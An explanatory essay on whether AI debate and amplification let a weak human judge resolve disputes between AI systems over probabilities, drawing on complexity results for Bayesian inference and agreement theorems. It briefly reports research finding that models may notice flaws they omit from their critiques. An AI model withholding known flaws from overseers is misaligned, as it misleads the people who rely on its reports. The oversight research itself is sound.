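# Whether AI debate and amplification can settle disputes when exact inference is intractable

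## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the aim as designing training methods that use powerful AI systems to help people supervise those same systems. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Probabilities are difficult for all of these methods to handle, because computing an exact probability from a model and a body of evidence is in general computationally infeasible, and so is approximating it. AI systems and their overseers therefore have to reason approximately, and two of them can disagree when nobody can compute who is right.

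Suppose two AI systems read the same trial reports, laboratory results and records of side effects for a new drug. One reports a probability of 0.8 that the drug is safe, and the other reports 0.2. A regulator has to decide whether to approve it. She can follow any single step of an argument and look up any single record, but she can't compute either probability herself, and asking a third system would only give her another estimate. Researchers call someone in her role the judge, meaning the party with limited abilities who decides which side wins.

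Language models already give different answers to questions close to this one. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four models from OpenAI and Google whether particular drugs had caused particular adverse events, in 337 assessments drawn from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.368 to 0.641 depending on the model and the style of prompt. Each model's answers were much more consistent with each other when the question was repeated (0.730 to 0.915), so asking again would have exposed few of the errors. Even the configuration with the best overall scores did badly on the middle verdict "Possible", though it did much better on "Certain", "Probable" and "Unlikely". The regulator,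 unlike Ha and colleagues, has no expert panel to check the answers against.

### Posterior probability

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are rival estimates of a posterior probability, which is the probability of a claim given a model and the observed evidence. Bayes' rule says how to get it. For a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true. The FDA uses the same terms in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), where the prior captures what was known before a study, the likelihood summarises the study's data, and the posterior combines them.

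Suppose 1 in 10 drugs of a certain type harms the liver, and a warning sign in the blood turns up in trials of 80% of the harmful drugs and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 drugs, 100 are harmful, and 80 of those show the sign. The other 900 are harmless, and 90 of those show it too. So 170 drugs show the sign, and 90 of them are harmless. The probability that a drug with the sign is harmless therefore falls from a prior of 0.9 to a posterior of 90/170, or about 0.53.

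If the analyst had started by believing that 3 in 10 such drugs are harmful, the same sign would have left a probability of only 0.23. So two systems can both calculate correctly and still report very different figures because they started from different priors. A judge can uncover this disagreement by asking each side what it assumed, and the FDA guidance tells companies to state and justify their priors in advance. The dispute is harder to settle when both systems use the same model, including the same prior. Then there is only one right answer, at most one of the systems has it, and the difficulty is in calculating it.

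The denominator, P(E), is hard to compute because it adds up the probabilities of every way the evidence could have come about. In the example there were two ways, a harmful drug or a harmless one. A realistic model has many unknowns, such as whether each patient took the full dose, whether a laboratory misread a sample, and whether some other medicine was the cause. Each yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations, and 300 of them give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms avoid listing the combinations when the model has a convenient structure. The hardness theorems concern models without such structure.

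AI systems can then only approximate the answer. One system might sample a few million combinations at random, and another might ignore connections it estimates to be weak. Such approximate reasoners may be wrong by an unknown amount. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the need for too much computation as one reason a person may fail to answer a question correctly even though a right answer exists. The drug's posterior probability is a clear example, and the machines may fail to answer it correctly as well.

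### Kinds of hard problem

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", which has three yes-or-no variables, is enough to introduce the classes that matter for debate. Four of the eight ways to set the variables make the formula true.

| Class | Typical question | Answer for the small formula |
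|---|---|---|
| P | Does this particular setting make the formula true? | For a = yes, b = no, c = yes: it does |
| NP | Is there a setting that makes it true? | Yes |
| #P | How many settings make it true? | 4 |
| PP | Do more than half of the settings make it true? | No, exactly half do |
| PSPACE | If two players take turns setting the variables, one wanting "true" and the other "false", who wins? | With a and c to set, the first player wins by choosing "yes" both times |

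P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists treat such problems as feasible. For NP problems, a "yes" comes with a short proof that is easy to check, here a setting that works, though finding one may take a very long time. Problems in #P ask for a count, which has no obvious proof of this kind, because showing the judge four working settings does not show that there is no fifth. PP turns counting into a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than half of the settings work. For the small formula, one more working setting would change the answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes counting, since a machine can run through all the settings and keep a tally.

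If a fair coin toss sets each of the formula's three variables, the probability that the formula is true is the number of solutions divided by eight. Anyone who could always compute exact probabilities could therefore always count solutions.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no such method exists, and hardness results usually rest on that belief or a similar one. These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that handles every input, but they don't establish how many inputs are difficult or whether those inputs arise in practice. A person can solve a ten-line logic puzzle from an NP-hard family but could not add up a trillion numbers by hand, even though addition is one of the easiest problems in theory.

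### Oracles

Theorists model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. A program can use the answers but cannot look inside the oracle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the program represents a plan written in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle represents asking a person for a judgment.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Under the plan, the reviewer leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, so each study requires one call to the oracle. An AI system could carry out the whole plan by predicting what an expert would say each time. The judge would then want to confirm the result while asking humans very few questions, because their answers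 are slow and expensive.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. Such analyses therefore cannot represent a regulator who misreads a liver scan. The paper instead allows the person to carry out a check wrongly, and its guarantees depend on how often this happens.

### Four ways for a weak judge to supervise a strong system

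In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human then picks the winner. OpenAI's plain-language account, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the agents to expert witnesses before a jury. The agents narrow their disagreement until it depends on a fact simple enough to judge directly. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to be tested by experiment. The verdicts are also meant to serve as rewards in training. Under the plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), rewarding honesty could produce honest systems, but a judge who keeps picking the wrong winner would reinforce the wrong behavior.

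In amplification, models cooperate instead of arguing against each other. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round.

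Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from a reward model, a program that learns from human feedback to score an agent's behaviour. In the recursive version, each trained agent helps the person evaluate the next, more capable one. If that next agent writes novels, for example, earlier agents might summarise the plot and check the grammar. This requires evaluation to be easier than production, and Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions can be an exception. A bare "yes" to "Is the drug safe?" is as hard to assess as to produce. They propose requiring an explanation along with the answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

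AI-assisted critique is the simplest of the four. A model points out flaws in a piece of work, and a person judges the criticisms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also found evidence that even large models may detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weaker party writes the critique and the stronger model revises its answer, because commenting on an answer is often easier than grading it.

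Irving and colleagues connect these schemes to the complexity classes by replacing the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This judge can answer questions in P unaided and check proposed answers to questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, it can answer any question in PSPACE, which includes counting problems. They call this only an analogy, and it has drawn criticism for treating the AI as a machine with unlimited computing power. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts that people have not. *Debate update* similarly distinguishes what a model knows by step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to verify, from what it has picked up by generalising from data. If the figure of 0.8 came from patterns in millions of patient records, the system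 that reported it may have no chain of steps to show the regulator.

### The sceptical argument

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that no amount of debating could help her.

1. Exact inference, the precise computation of a posterior probability from a fully specified model, is infeasible.
2. Approximating a posterior probability with a guarantee on the error is infeasible too.
3. So capable reasoners can differ over the same model and evidence without either having made a detectable mistake.
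4. A judge weaker than both cannot compute what they could not.
5. Hence the judge cannot settle the dispute.

The closest published relative is David Kinney's essay *longtermism and computational complexity*, which is about ethics and doesn't involve a judge. Kinney starts from a 1990 theorem that it is NP-hard to decide, for an arbitrary probabilistic model, whether a given event has any chance of happening. He adds the principle that people should take costly steps against sufficiently bad catastrophes if they are possible, but none if they are impossible. There may then be no efficient way to tell which catastrophes call for action, so he concludes that the principle may not be action-guiding. This relies on the strict standard that a rule guides action only if one can efficiently work out what it requires in any given case. Someone satisfied with doing so in most of the cases that come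 up could accept the theorem and reject the conclusion. "Settle" in step 5 needs the same scrutiny, because a method might fail on some disputes and still decide many others.

Irving and colleagues had a version of this worry. They observe that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and they doubt that a debate following a single line of argument will always give the right result when the answer depends on weighing many pieces of evidence.

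The next section examines premises 1 and 2, which are mathematical claims. The section after it covers premise 3 and whether two reasoners who share their evidence can reach agreement through discussion. The move from premise 4 to step 5 assumes that a judge who cannot compute a probability cannot check one either. The section on checking probabilities tests this assumption, and the section on the debate theorems covers what the debaters and the judge must be like for a check to work. The sections on flaws that nobody can find and on arguments that survive small errors return to the word "detectable" in premise 3. The hardest case for step 5 is a dispute where neither debater knows the answer. The experiments with human and AI judges bear on both premise 4 and step 5.

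## What the hardness results for probabilistic inference prove

Premises 1 and 2 of the sceptical argument rest on theorems from the 1990s about Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram. Each variable is a node, arrows run from a variable to the ones that depend on it directly, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Every node has a table listing the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. In the regulator's model, "liver damage" might have the parents "took the drug" and "drinks heavily", so its table would have four rows. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

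P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn).

A Bayesian network can represent a large model compactly when each variable has few parents. With at most three parents each, 300 yes-or-no variables need no more than 2,400 table rows, although they have about 2 × 10^90 joint states. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the hardness theorems measure the size of a problem by its tables. A polynomial-time method would therefore have to finish in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of those tables.

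### Exact inference, counting and explanation

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The idea is to turn a logical formula into a network, as Park and Darwiche (2004) do in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*. Each variable of the formula becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose parents are the parts it connects and whose probability table is the ordinary truth table, written in zeros and ones. The last node is true exactly when the whole formula is. A fast method for exact inference could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, by checking whether the probability that the last node is true is above zero.

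Exact probabilities also yield the number of solutions, as with the coin tosses earlier, so exact inference is #P-hard. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) shows that counting solutions is intractable even for some very simple formulas, including monotone and Horn formulas. A monotone formula contains no "not", so setting every variable to "true" satisfies it. A Horn formula consists of rules such as "if p and q, then r", and a computer can check in linear time whether it has a solution. Even approximating the count is intractable in most of the restricted cases Roth studied. Two AI systems could therefore agree that an outcome is possible, and prove it, without having any feasible way to work out how probable it is.

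A regulator could ask for something harder still, such as the most likely explanation of a patient's illness. If the explanation has to fix every unknown in the model, researchers call it the most probable explanation, and deciding whether any explanation exceeds a given probability is NP-complete. (A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.) Anyone can check a proposed explanation by multiplying table entries. Park and Darwiche studied explanations that cover only some of the unknowns, such as the state of the liver and kidneys, while the calculation sums over all the possibilities for the others, such as laboratory mistakes. This version, known as MAP, is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP search could solve with an oracle for PP questions. The search needs the oracle because each candidate explanation requires its own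 sum. MAP remains that hard even with no evidence and every table entry close to 1/2.

The two kinds of explanation can also support different conclusions. Suppose the most probable full story has a probability of 0.3, and in it the drug damages the liver. Seven other stories, each with a probability of 0.1, leave the liver unharmed. The liver is then unharmed with probability 0.7, even though the most probable story includes liver damage. Debaters who each defended their best story might never get to the probability of liver damage, which is the number the regulator needs.

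### Approximation and the formula network

Premise 2 is about estimates, whose error researchers measure as either additive or relative. If the true probability is 0.02, an estimate with an additive error of at most 0.1 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, while one with a relative error of at most 10% must be between about 0.018 and 0.022.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 for posterior probabilities in every network. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) reports that their proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per node, and that the hardness carries over to relative error. Huggins notes that the result also covers randomised algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally, unless a second widely held belief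 about complexity classes is false. A program that always prints 0.5 is never off by more than 1/2, so under these assumptions no fast algorithm can offer a better worst-case guarantee.

A small model, the formula network, shows how this comes about. Take any formula F with n variables.

1. A is a fair coin that comes up 1 or 0.
2. X is a string of n more fair bits, one for each variable of F.
3. The evidence E is true in two cases: if A = 1 and X satisfies F, or if A = 0 and every bit of X is 1.

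The question is how probable A = 1 is, given E. There are 2^(n+1) equally likely combinations of A and X. If F has s solutions, then s of these combinations make E true with A = 1, and exactly one makes E true with A = 0. So

P(A = 1 | E) = s / (s + 1).

For the small formula from the previous section, n is 3 and s is 4. Of the 16 combinations, five fit the evidence, and four of those have A = 1, which gives 0.8.

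If F has no solution, the posterior is 0. If it has at least one, the posterior is at least 1/2. An estimate with an additive error below 1/4 must therefore fall below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so anyone who could guarantee such estimates for every formula could decide satisfiability. Loading the coin extends this to larger errors. If A = 1 has a prior probability of 0.99, the posterior is either 0 or at least 0.99, and an estimate with any error below 0.495 distinguishes the two cases. With the fair coin, the exact posterior p also gives the number of solutions, s = p / (1 − p).

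Suppose the two systems that disagree about the drug were using a formula network, and each claimed its figure was accurate to within 0.2. The figure of 0.8 would then imply that F has a solution, and the figure of 0.2 that it has none. The first system could settle the matter by producing a solution, but the second has no comparably short proof that F has none. The protocols for checking a count have to overcome this difficulty.

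### What sampling can and cannot do

Additive estimates take little computation when there is no evidence to condition on. A program draws values for the parents, then for their children, and so on through the network, and records how often the event occurs. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its true value, 2,000 such draws give an additive error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But Kwisthout points out that an estimate with an error below 1/2^(n+1) would reveal whether most settings of a formula's n variables satisfy it, which is a PP-hard question. Guaranteeing a relative error is hard even without evidence, because the estimate has to be 0 when the true probability is 0 and above 0 otherwise.

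Estimating P(A = 1 and E) and P(E) by sampling, then dividing them using Bayes' rule, does not work in general. Pradhan and Dagum (1996) explain why in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*. When the evidence is rare, both probabilities are tiny, so an estimate of 0 for each is well within the permitted additive error, and the ratio is then 0/0. If the relative errors of the two estimates are bounded instead, so is the relative error of their ratio. For example, two estimates that are each within 10% give a ratio within 21%.

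Rejection sampling conditions on the evidence directly, by drawing from the whole model and throwing away every draw in which E is false. The number of draws it needs grows in proportion to 1/P(E). In a formula network with n = 20 the evidence is rare unless F has many solutions:

| Solutions of F | P(A = 1 given E) | How often E occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | once in 2,097,152 draws |
| 1 | 0.5 | once in 1,048,576 draws |
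| 4 | 0.8 | once in about 419,000 draws |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | once in about 2,100 draws |

With 20 bits and no solutions, a million draws have a 62% chance of never producing the evidence E. This is a minor problem, because a computer can list all the settings instead. With 300 bits and no solutions, E occurs once in about 4 × 10^90 draws, and listing the settings is also infeasible.

More refined samplers have the same problem. Likelihood weighting holds the evidence fixed and weights each draw by how well it predicts that evidence, but in the formula network every weight is either 0 or 1, so the weighting doesn't help. Gibbs sampling starts from a state that fits the evidence and changes one variable at a time. Suppose F has exactly one solution, which contains several zeros. The correct posterior probability that A = 1 is 1/2. A sampler that starts with A = 0 and all bits equal to 1 can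 never leave that state, because any single change makes E false, so it reports a probability of 0. Another that starts with A = 1 and the solution is also stuck, and reports 1. Both follow the procedure correctly on the same model and evidence, and running them longer would change neither figure. This is close to what premise 3 describes, although here comparing the starting points could reveal the problem.

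Pradhan and Dagum's algorithms guard against false confidence by running until they have accumulated enough successful draws, so a user finds out when a problem is taking too long. For a target of 10% relative error and 95% confidence, they need a score equivalent to about 1,170 successes. For P(A = 1 and E) in a formula network whose formula F has no solutions, the score stays at zero and the algorithm never stops. A user watching it run couldn't tell whether F has no solutions or very few.

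### Networks that are easy

Exact inference is tractable for some networks. A program can remove the variables one at a time, each time multiplying together the tables that mention the variable and summing over its values. This leaves a new table over the variables it was connected to. Park and Darwiche show that the amount of computation depends on the largest table produced, which depends on the order of removal. A network's treewidth measures the size of that largest table under the best order. For yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 10 means a table with 2^11, or 2,048, entries. A network of 300 variables with this treewidth would need around 600,000 table entries in total, which a laptop can handle easily. Kwisthout describes low treewidth as necessary for fast exact inference, and as sufficient if each variable has only a few possible values.

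Dagum and Luby found a different kind of exception in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997). They confirmed that approximation is NP-hard when a network contains extreme conditional probabilities, ones arbitrarily close to 0, and gave an algorithm for networks without them. A network's local variance bound is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities listed for the same value of a node. If all the entries lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the bound is at most 2. When the bound is modest and the number of evidence nodes is fixed, the algorithm reaches any chosen relative error in polynomial time, with a small chance of failure. The formula network doesn't qualify, because its logical nodes have entries of 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard.

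The condition on the number of evidence nodes matters because Pradhan and Dagum's ceiling on the number of samples rises exponentially with the number of evidence and query nodes. For a local variance bound of 2, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, the ceiling is about 47,000 samples for five such nodes, 1.5 billion for 20, and 1.6 × 10^15 for 40. Sampling often finishes well before reaching it. But Kwisthout reports that if the amount of evidence is unlimited, approximation within any additive error below 1/2 is NP-hard again, even when no individual probability is extreme. Many weak clues can together constrain the unknowns about as tightly as a rule of logic. A drug trial with thousands of patient records has thousands of evidence nodes, so the 1997 algorithm alone gives the regulator little assurance.

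Extra evidence can make approximate inference easier. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) use a dependence value, which is the product of a similar ratio for every node, given the evidence. When this product grows only polynomially with the size of the network, they can approximate posteriors in polynomial time, even though exact inference over the same class of networks remains NP-hard. This condition is demanding, because 100 nodes with a ratio of only 1.1 each already have a product of nearly 14,000, and the running time grows with the fourth power of the product. In *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (early 1990s), Dagum and Horvitz note that extra evidence tends to lower the dependence value. The largest reductions come from observing the parents of strongly dependent nodes. For example, a record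 of the dose each patient took would help more than another blood result.

Satisfiability solvers, which are programs that search for a solution to a formula, often succeed on very large formulas despite the worst-case theorems. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) asked which estimates a perfect solver would make feasible. One is a randomised estimate of the number of solutions within a chosen relative error, and working programs of this type handle formulas with almost a million variables. Huggins's summary, which places relative approximation among the #P-complete problems, is therefore too pessimistic about randomised estimates. Deciding whether the count exceeds an exact threshold remains about as hard as counting, because a series of such answers would determine the count.

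The threshold question gets much easier if there is a gap, so that the solver only has to distinguish at least c solutions from fewer than a quarter of c. Suppose c is 1,024. Ten random parity checks, each testing whether a random selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones, sort the settings into 1,024 cells. If F has far more than 1,024 solutions, a randomly chosen cell probably contains one, and if F has far fewer, the cell is probably empty. The solver searches the cell for a solution, and a few repetitions make the answer reliable. A regulator who needs to know whether the risk of liver damage is above or below 5% is asking the harder question. If she only needs to distinguish a risk above 5% from one below 1%, her question is much easier to answer, provided that somebody has a good enough solver.

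### From the worst case to real disputes

These theorems are worst-case results, so they don't establish that any particular dispute is hard. For a single network, there is a trivial fast program that just prints the correct answer. The sceptical argument needs a further reason to get from "no method works for every network" to "these two systems could not work out this probability".

Many people who work with probability models doubt that the hard cases arise in practice. Their models come from medicine or engineering, and nobody designed them to encode logical puzzles. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* gives the NP-hardness results but adds that problems often have structure, such as conditional independence, that an algorithm can exploit. *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* studies two-layer networks in which the probability of each child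 depends on a weighted sum of its parents. Exact inference is intractable in large networks of this type, but an algorithm can compute rigorous upper and lower bounds on many of the probabilities of interest, with proven rates of convergence as the network grows. Dagum and Horvitz argue that worst-case intractability is no reason to stop looking for faster methods.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating Bayesian inference is also NP-hard, so calling a model approximate doesn't make it feasible. They were responding to cognitive scientists who had defended Bayesian models of the mind by saying that people only approximate the calculations. In the most probable explanation problem, for example, it is NP-hard to find an explanation that reaches even some fixed, low probability. They accept that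 approximate algorithms often run quickly and perform well, but think this happens because the inputs belong to a restricted class on which the problem is tractable. They say the modeller should identify the restriction, such as low treewidth, and show that it holds.

This seems right to me as far as guarantees go, and it changes what each side of a dispute has to show.

A system can support its estimate by naming the structure it relies on, and some structures are easy for a judge to verify. An order for removing the variables demonstrates low treewidth, since the judge can follow it and see how large the tables get. The judge can also read the local variance bound from the network's conditional probability tables. The dependence value is harder to verify. Dagum and Horvitz call it easy to compute, but under the definition Kwisthout uses, computing it normally requires the posteriors that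 the algorithm is meant to estimate.

Most estimates from today's AI systems come with no such demonstration. The textbook section distinguishes approximations with bounds that always hold, approximations with bounds that hold with a stated probability, and best efforts that may sometimes be badly wrong. If a language model reads the trial reports and answers "0.8", that answer is a best effort, and often no explicit network underlies it. The theorems concern guarantees, so they don't establish how often such answers are right. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest two reasons why methods with poor worst-case behaviour do well in practice: the applications may not have needed sound answers, or the problems may have belonged to an easy subclass. They call for research into which reason is correct, and consider inference without error bounds inappropriate for diagnosing a life-threatening disease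 when the therapy is risky.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) weakens the hope that hard cases are always rare. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Doctors and engineers would like to use them for posterior sampling, for instance to draw plausible full images that fit an incomplete MRI scan. The paper proves that posterior sampling can take more than polynomial time, even when the model generates images quickly without a measurement to match. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on average.

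The proof centers on a prior over pairs consisting of a random string and the output of a one-way function f on that string. Drawing a pair is easy, since it only requires picking a string and computing f. But if the measurement contains only the output, a posterior sample has to include a string that produces it, and finding one means inverting f. Gupta and colleagues also had to ensure that a neural network of reasonable size could represent this prior at every level of noise, since otherwise the difficulty might lie in the model itself. They therefore encoded each bit of the output in the position of a very fine grid. Heavy noise blurs out the grid and leaves a simple distribution, while under light noise a network can round each value to the nearest grid point.

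The theorem rules out any polynomial-time sampler that is approximately right for at least 90% of measurements, so under this prior the hardness affects typical evidence. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, then rejection sampling, whose running time is exponential in the number of measurements, is close to the best general method. The prior is artificial, however. Gupta and colleagues don't show that the distribution of real MRI scans contains anything like a one-way function, and they acknowledge that existing posterior samplers have given promising results in experiments, though all of them fail on some inputs.

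## Whether two reasoners with the same evidence can be talked into agreement

Under premise 3 of the sceptical argument, two capable reasoners can differ over the same model and evidence without either making a detectable mistake. Aumann's agreement theorem implies that honest Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, which seems to rule this out. Whether the theorem applies to the regulator's two systems depends on why their figures differ.

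### Information, priors and computation

The systems could have reached 0.8 and 0.2 in several ways. One may have read a laboratory report that the other never saw, in which case exchanging documents would remove the difference. They may have read the same documents but started from different priors, like the analysts who assumed that 1 in 10 or 3 in 10 drugs harm the liver. Or they may share both the documents and the prior but have approximated the answer differently, one by drawing random samples and the other by ignoring weak connections. Only this last difference comes from intractability, so unlimited computing power would remove it but not the other two.

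Real disputes usually mix all of these. The regulator can partly separate them by giving both systems the same records and the same written model, including the prior. If both systems use what she gave them, any remaining disagreement comes from computation.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different information.

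- Both people start with the same prior over the possible states of the world.
- Each person's information sorts the states into groups. A person learns which group contains the true state and nothing more, and each knows how the other's information sorts the states.
- Each person's posterior is the exact probability of the event, given the group that person has learned.
- The posteriors are common knowledge. Both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

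The proof starts with the set of states that are still possible given only what is common knowledge. This set is made up of whole groups belonging to the first person. The event has probability q1 in each group, so it has probability q1 in the whole set. The set is also made up of whole groups belonging to the second person, so by the same reasoning the event has probability q2 in it. Therefore q1 = q2.

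Two reasoners can disagree even when each knows the other's posterior, if the posteriors are not common knowledge, as an example of Aumann's shows. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the drug is safe in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior probability that the drug is safe is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the posteriors are not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

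Alice and Bob can resolve this by announcing their estimates in turn. When Bob announces 1/3, he rules out state 4 for everyone. Alice then announces 1/2, which rules out state 3, because she would have announced 0 in that state. That leaves Bob with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2 as well. Neither had to describe any evidence, because each estimate revealed some of the information behind it.

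If both systems have the same records and the same model, however, their information sorts the states in the same way. Their exact posteriors are then equal before either says anything, so the theorem adds nothing. If one reports 0.8 and the other 0.2, at least one is not reporting an exact posterior, and the premise of exact calculation has failed. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested that they may attribute to each other errors in calculating posteriors. He had systematic psychological biases in mind, but the hardness theorems add a source of error that would affect an unbiased reasoner too.

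### Disagreement between reasoners who know their limits

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Robin Hanson (2003) considered two "Bayesian wannabes", agents that lack the computing power of a perfect Bayesian but try to come as close as they can. If the two would like to share a prior and their estimates meet some easily computed consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. That average is the same in every state of the world, so private information is irrelevant to it. Hanson concluded that such disagreements are not fundamentally about information.

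For the regulator, this turns a dispute about the drug into one about how reliable the systems are. If the first system keeps its estimate of 0.8 after receiving the second's estimate of 0.2, it should also be able to estimate which of them tends to be wrong, and by how much. She may be able to test that estimate against past drugs whose safety is now known. The test would be imperfect, because past drugs may not represent the cases the prior allows for, and even if she knew the average error correctly, she would not know the error for this drug.

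*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives a reason to listen to another party even if they have no extra information. People's beliefs depend partly on their style of analysis, their chosen assumptions and what they have been thinking about recently. Someone who doesn't know which of these contexts is most reliable should average over many. This works well when errors scatter evenly around the truth, which they don't always do. The two stuck Gibbs samplers in the previous section gave 0 and 1, and their average of 1/2 happened to be correct because the formula had one solution. With four such solutions, they would still give 0 and 1, but the correct posterior would be 0.8.

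### A short conversation between powerful reasoners

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long two people must talk before they agree. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) proves such a limit. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior but have different information, and take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. After a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), their estimates will be within ε of each other, except with probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor, however much each of them knows. Messages of two bits each are enough.

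To see why, imagine an eavesdropper who hears every message and knows nothing else. After Alice speaks, the eavesdropper's estimate matches hers, and after Bob speaks, it matches his. So as long as Alice and Bob are often more than ε apart, the eavesdropper's estimate often moves by more than ε. The average square of a Bayesian's estimate grows as information comes in, and here it grows by at least δε² per message. Since the estimate can't exceed 1, neither can its average square, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

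Someone still has to compute the messages. Aaronson gives both agents two subroutines and counts how often they use them:

1. They can evaluate the quantity in any fully specified state of the world.
2. They can draw random states from either agent's posterior distribution, given what that agent knew at the start.

With these, Alice can estimate her expectation by averaging over samples, but the estimate will be slightly off. If her exact expectation is close to the boundary between two possible messages, a small error could make her send the wrong one. Aaronson therefore has the agents add random noise to every message, even when they are perfect Bayesians. The noise has a triangular distribution, so small deviations are more likely than large ones, and a small error in Alice's estimate only slightly changes the probability of each message. Adding the noise at most doubles the bound on the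 number of messages.

To succeed, the limited agents must be almost indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians to a referee with unlimited computing power who sees the true state and the whole transcript. Alice draws many states that she considers possible. For each one, she draws many states that Bob would then consider possible, and so on, with as many levels as there will be messages. The number of subroutine calls does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for ε = δ = 1/2, which allows the estimates to be half the scale apart, it exceeds 2^36,864. Aaronson expected better algorithms to reduce this number, and pointed out that agents who could sample states consistent with the messages so far would do much better.

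The more serious problem is the sampling subroutine. Suppose both systems have observed the evidence E in a formula network and want the probability that A = 1. They can read off A in any given state, but the subroutine must also draw states from the posterior. If F has any solutions, at least half of all draws will have A = 1, and X will be a solution in each of those. Twenty draws would then include a solution with a probability above 99.9999%. If F has no solutions, every draw will have A = 0. Anyone with this subroutine could therefore decide whether any formula has a solution, and would usually find one if it exists. Aaronson's proof also works with approximate sampling, but if F has a solution, a sampler whose distribution is off by at most 0.1 would still produce one in at least 40% of draws.

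Two systems that had the same evidence and could sample from the posterior would have little to discuss. By averaging about 740 samples, each could estimate the posterior probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, so their estimates would normally differ by at most 0.1 before they exchanged any messages. When the evidence is shared, the theorem therefore assumes away the computational difficulty that caused the dispute.

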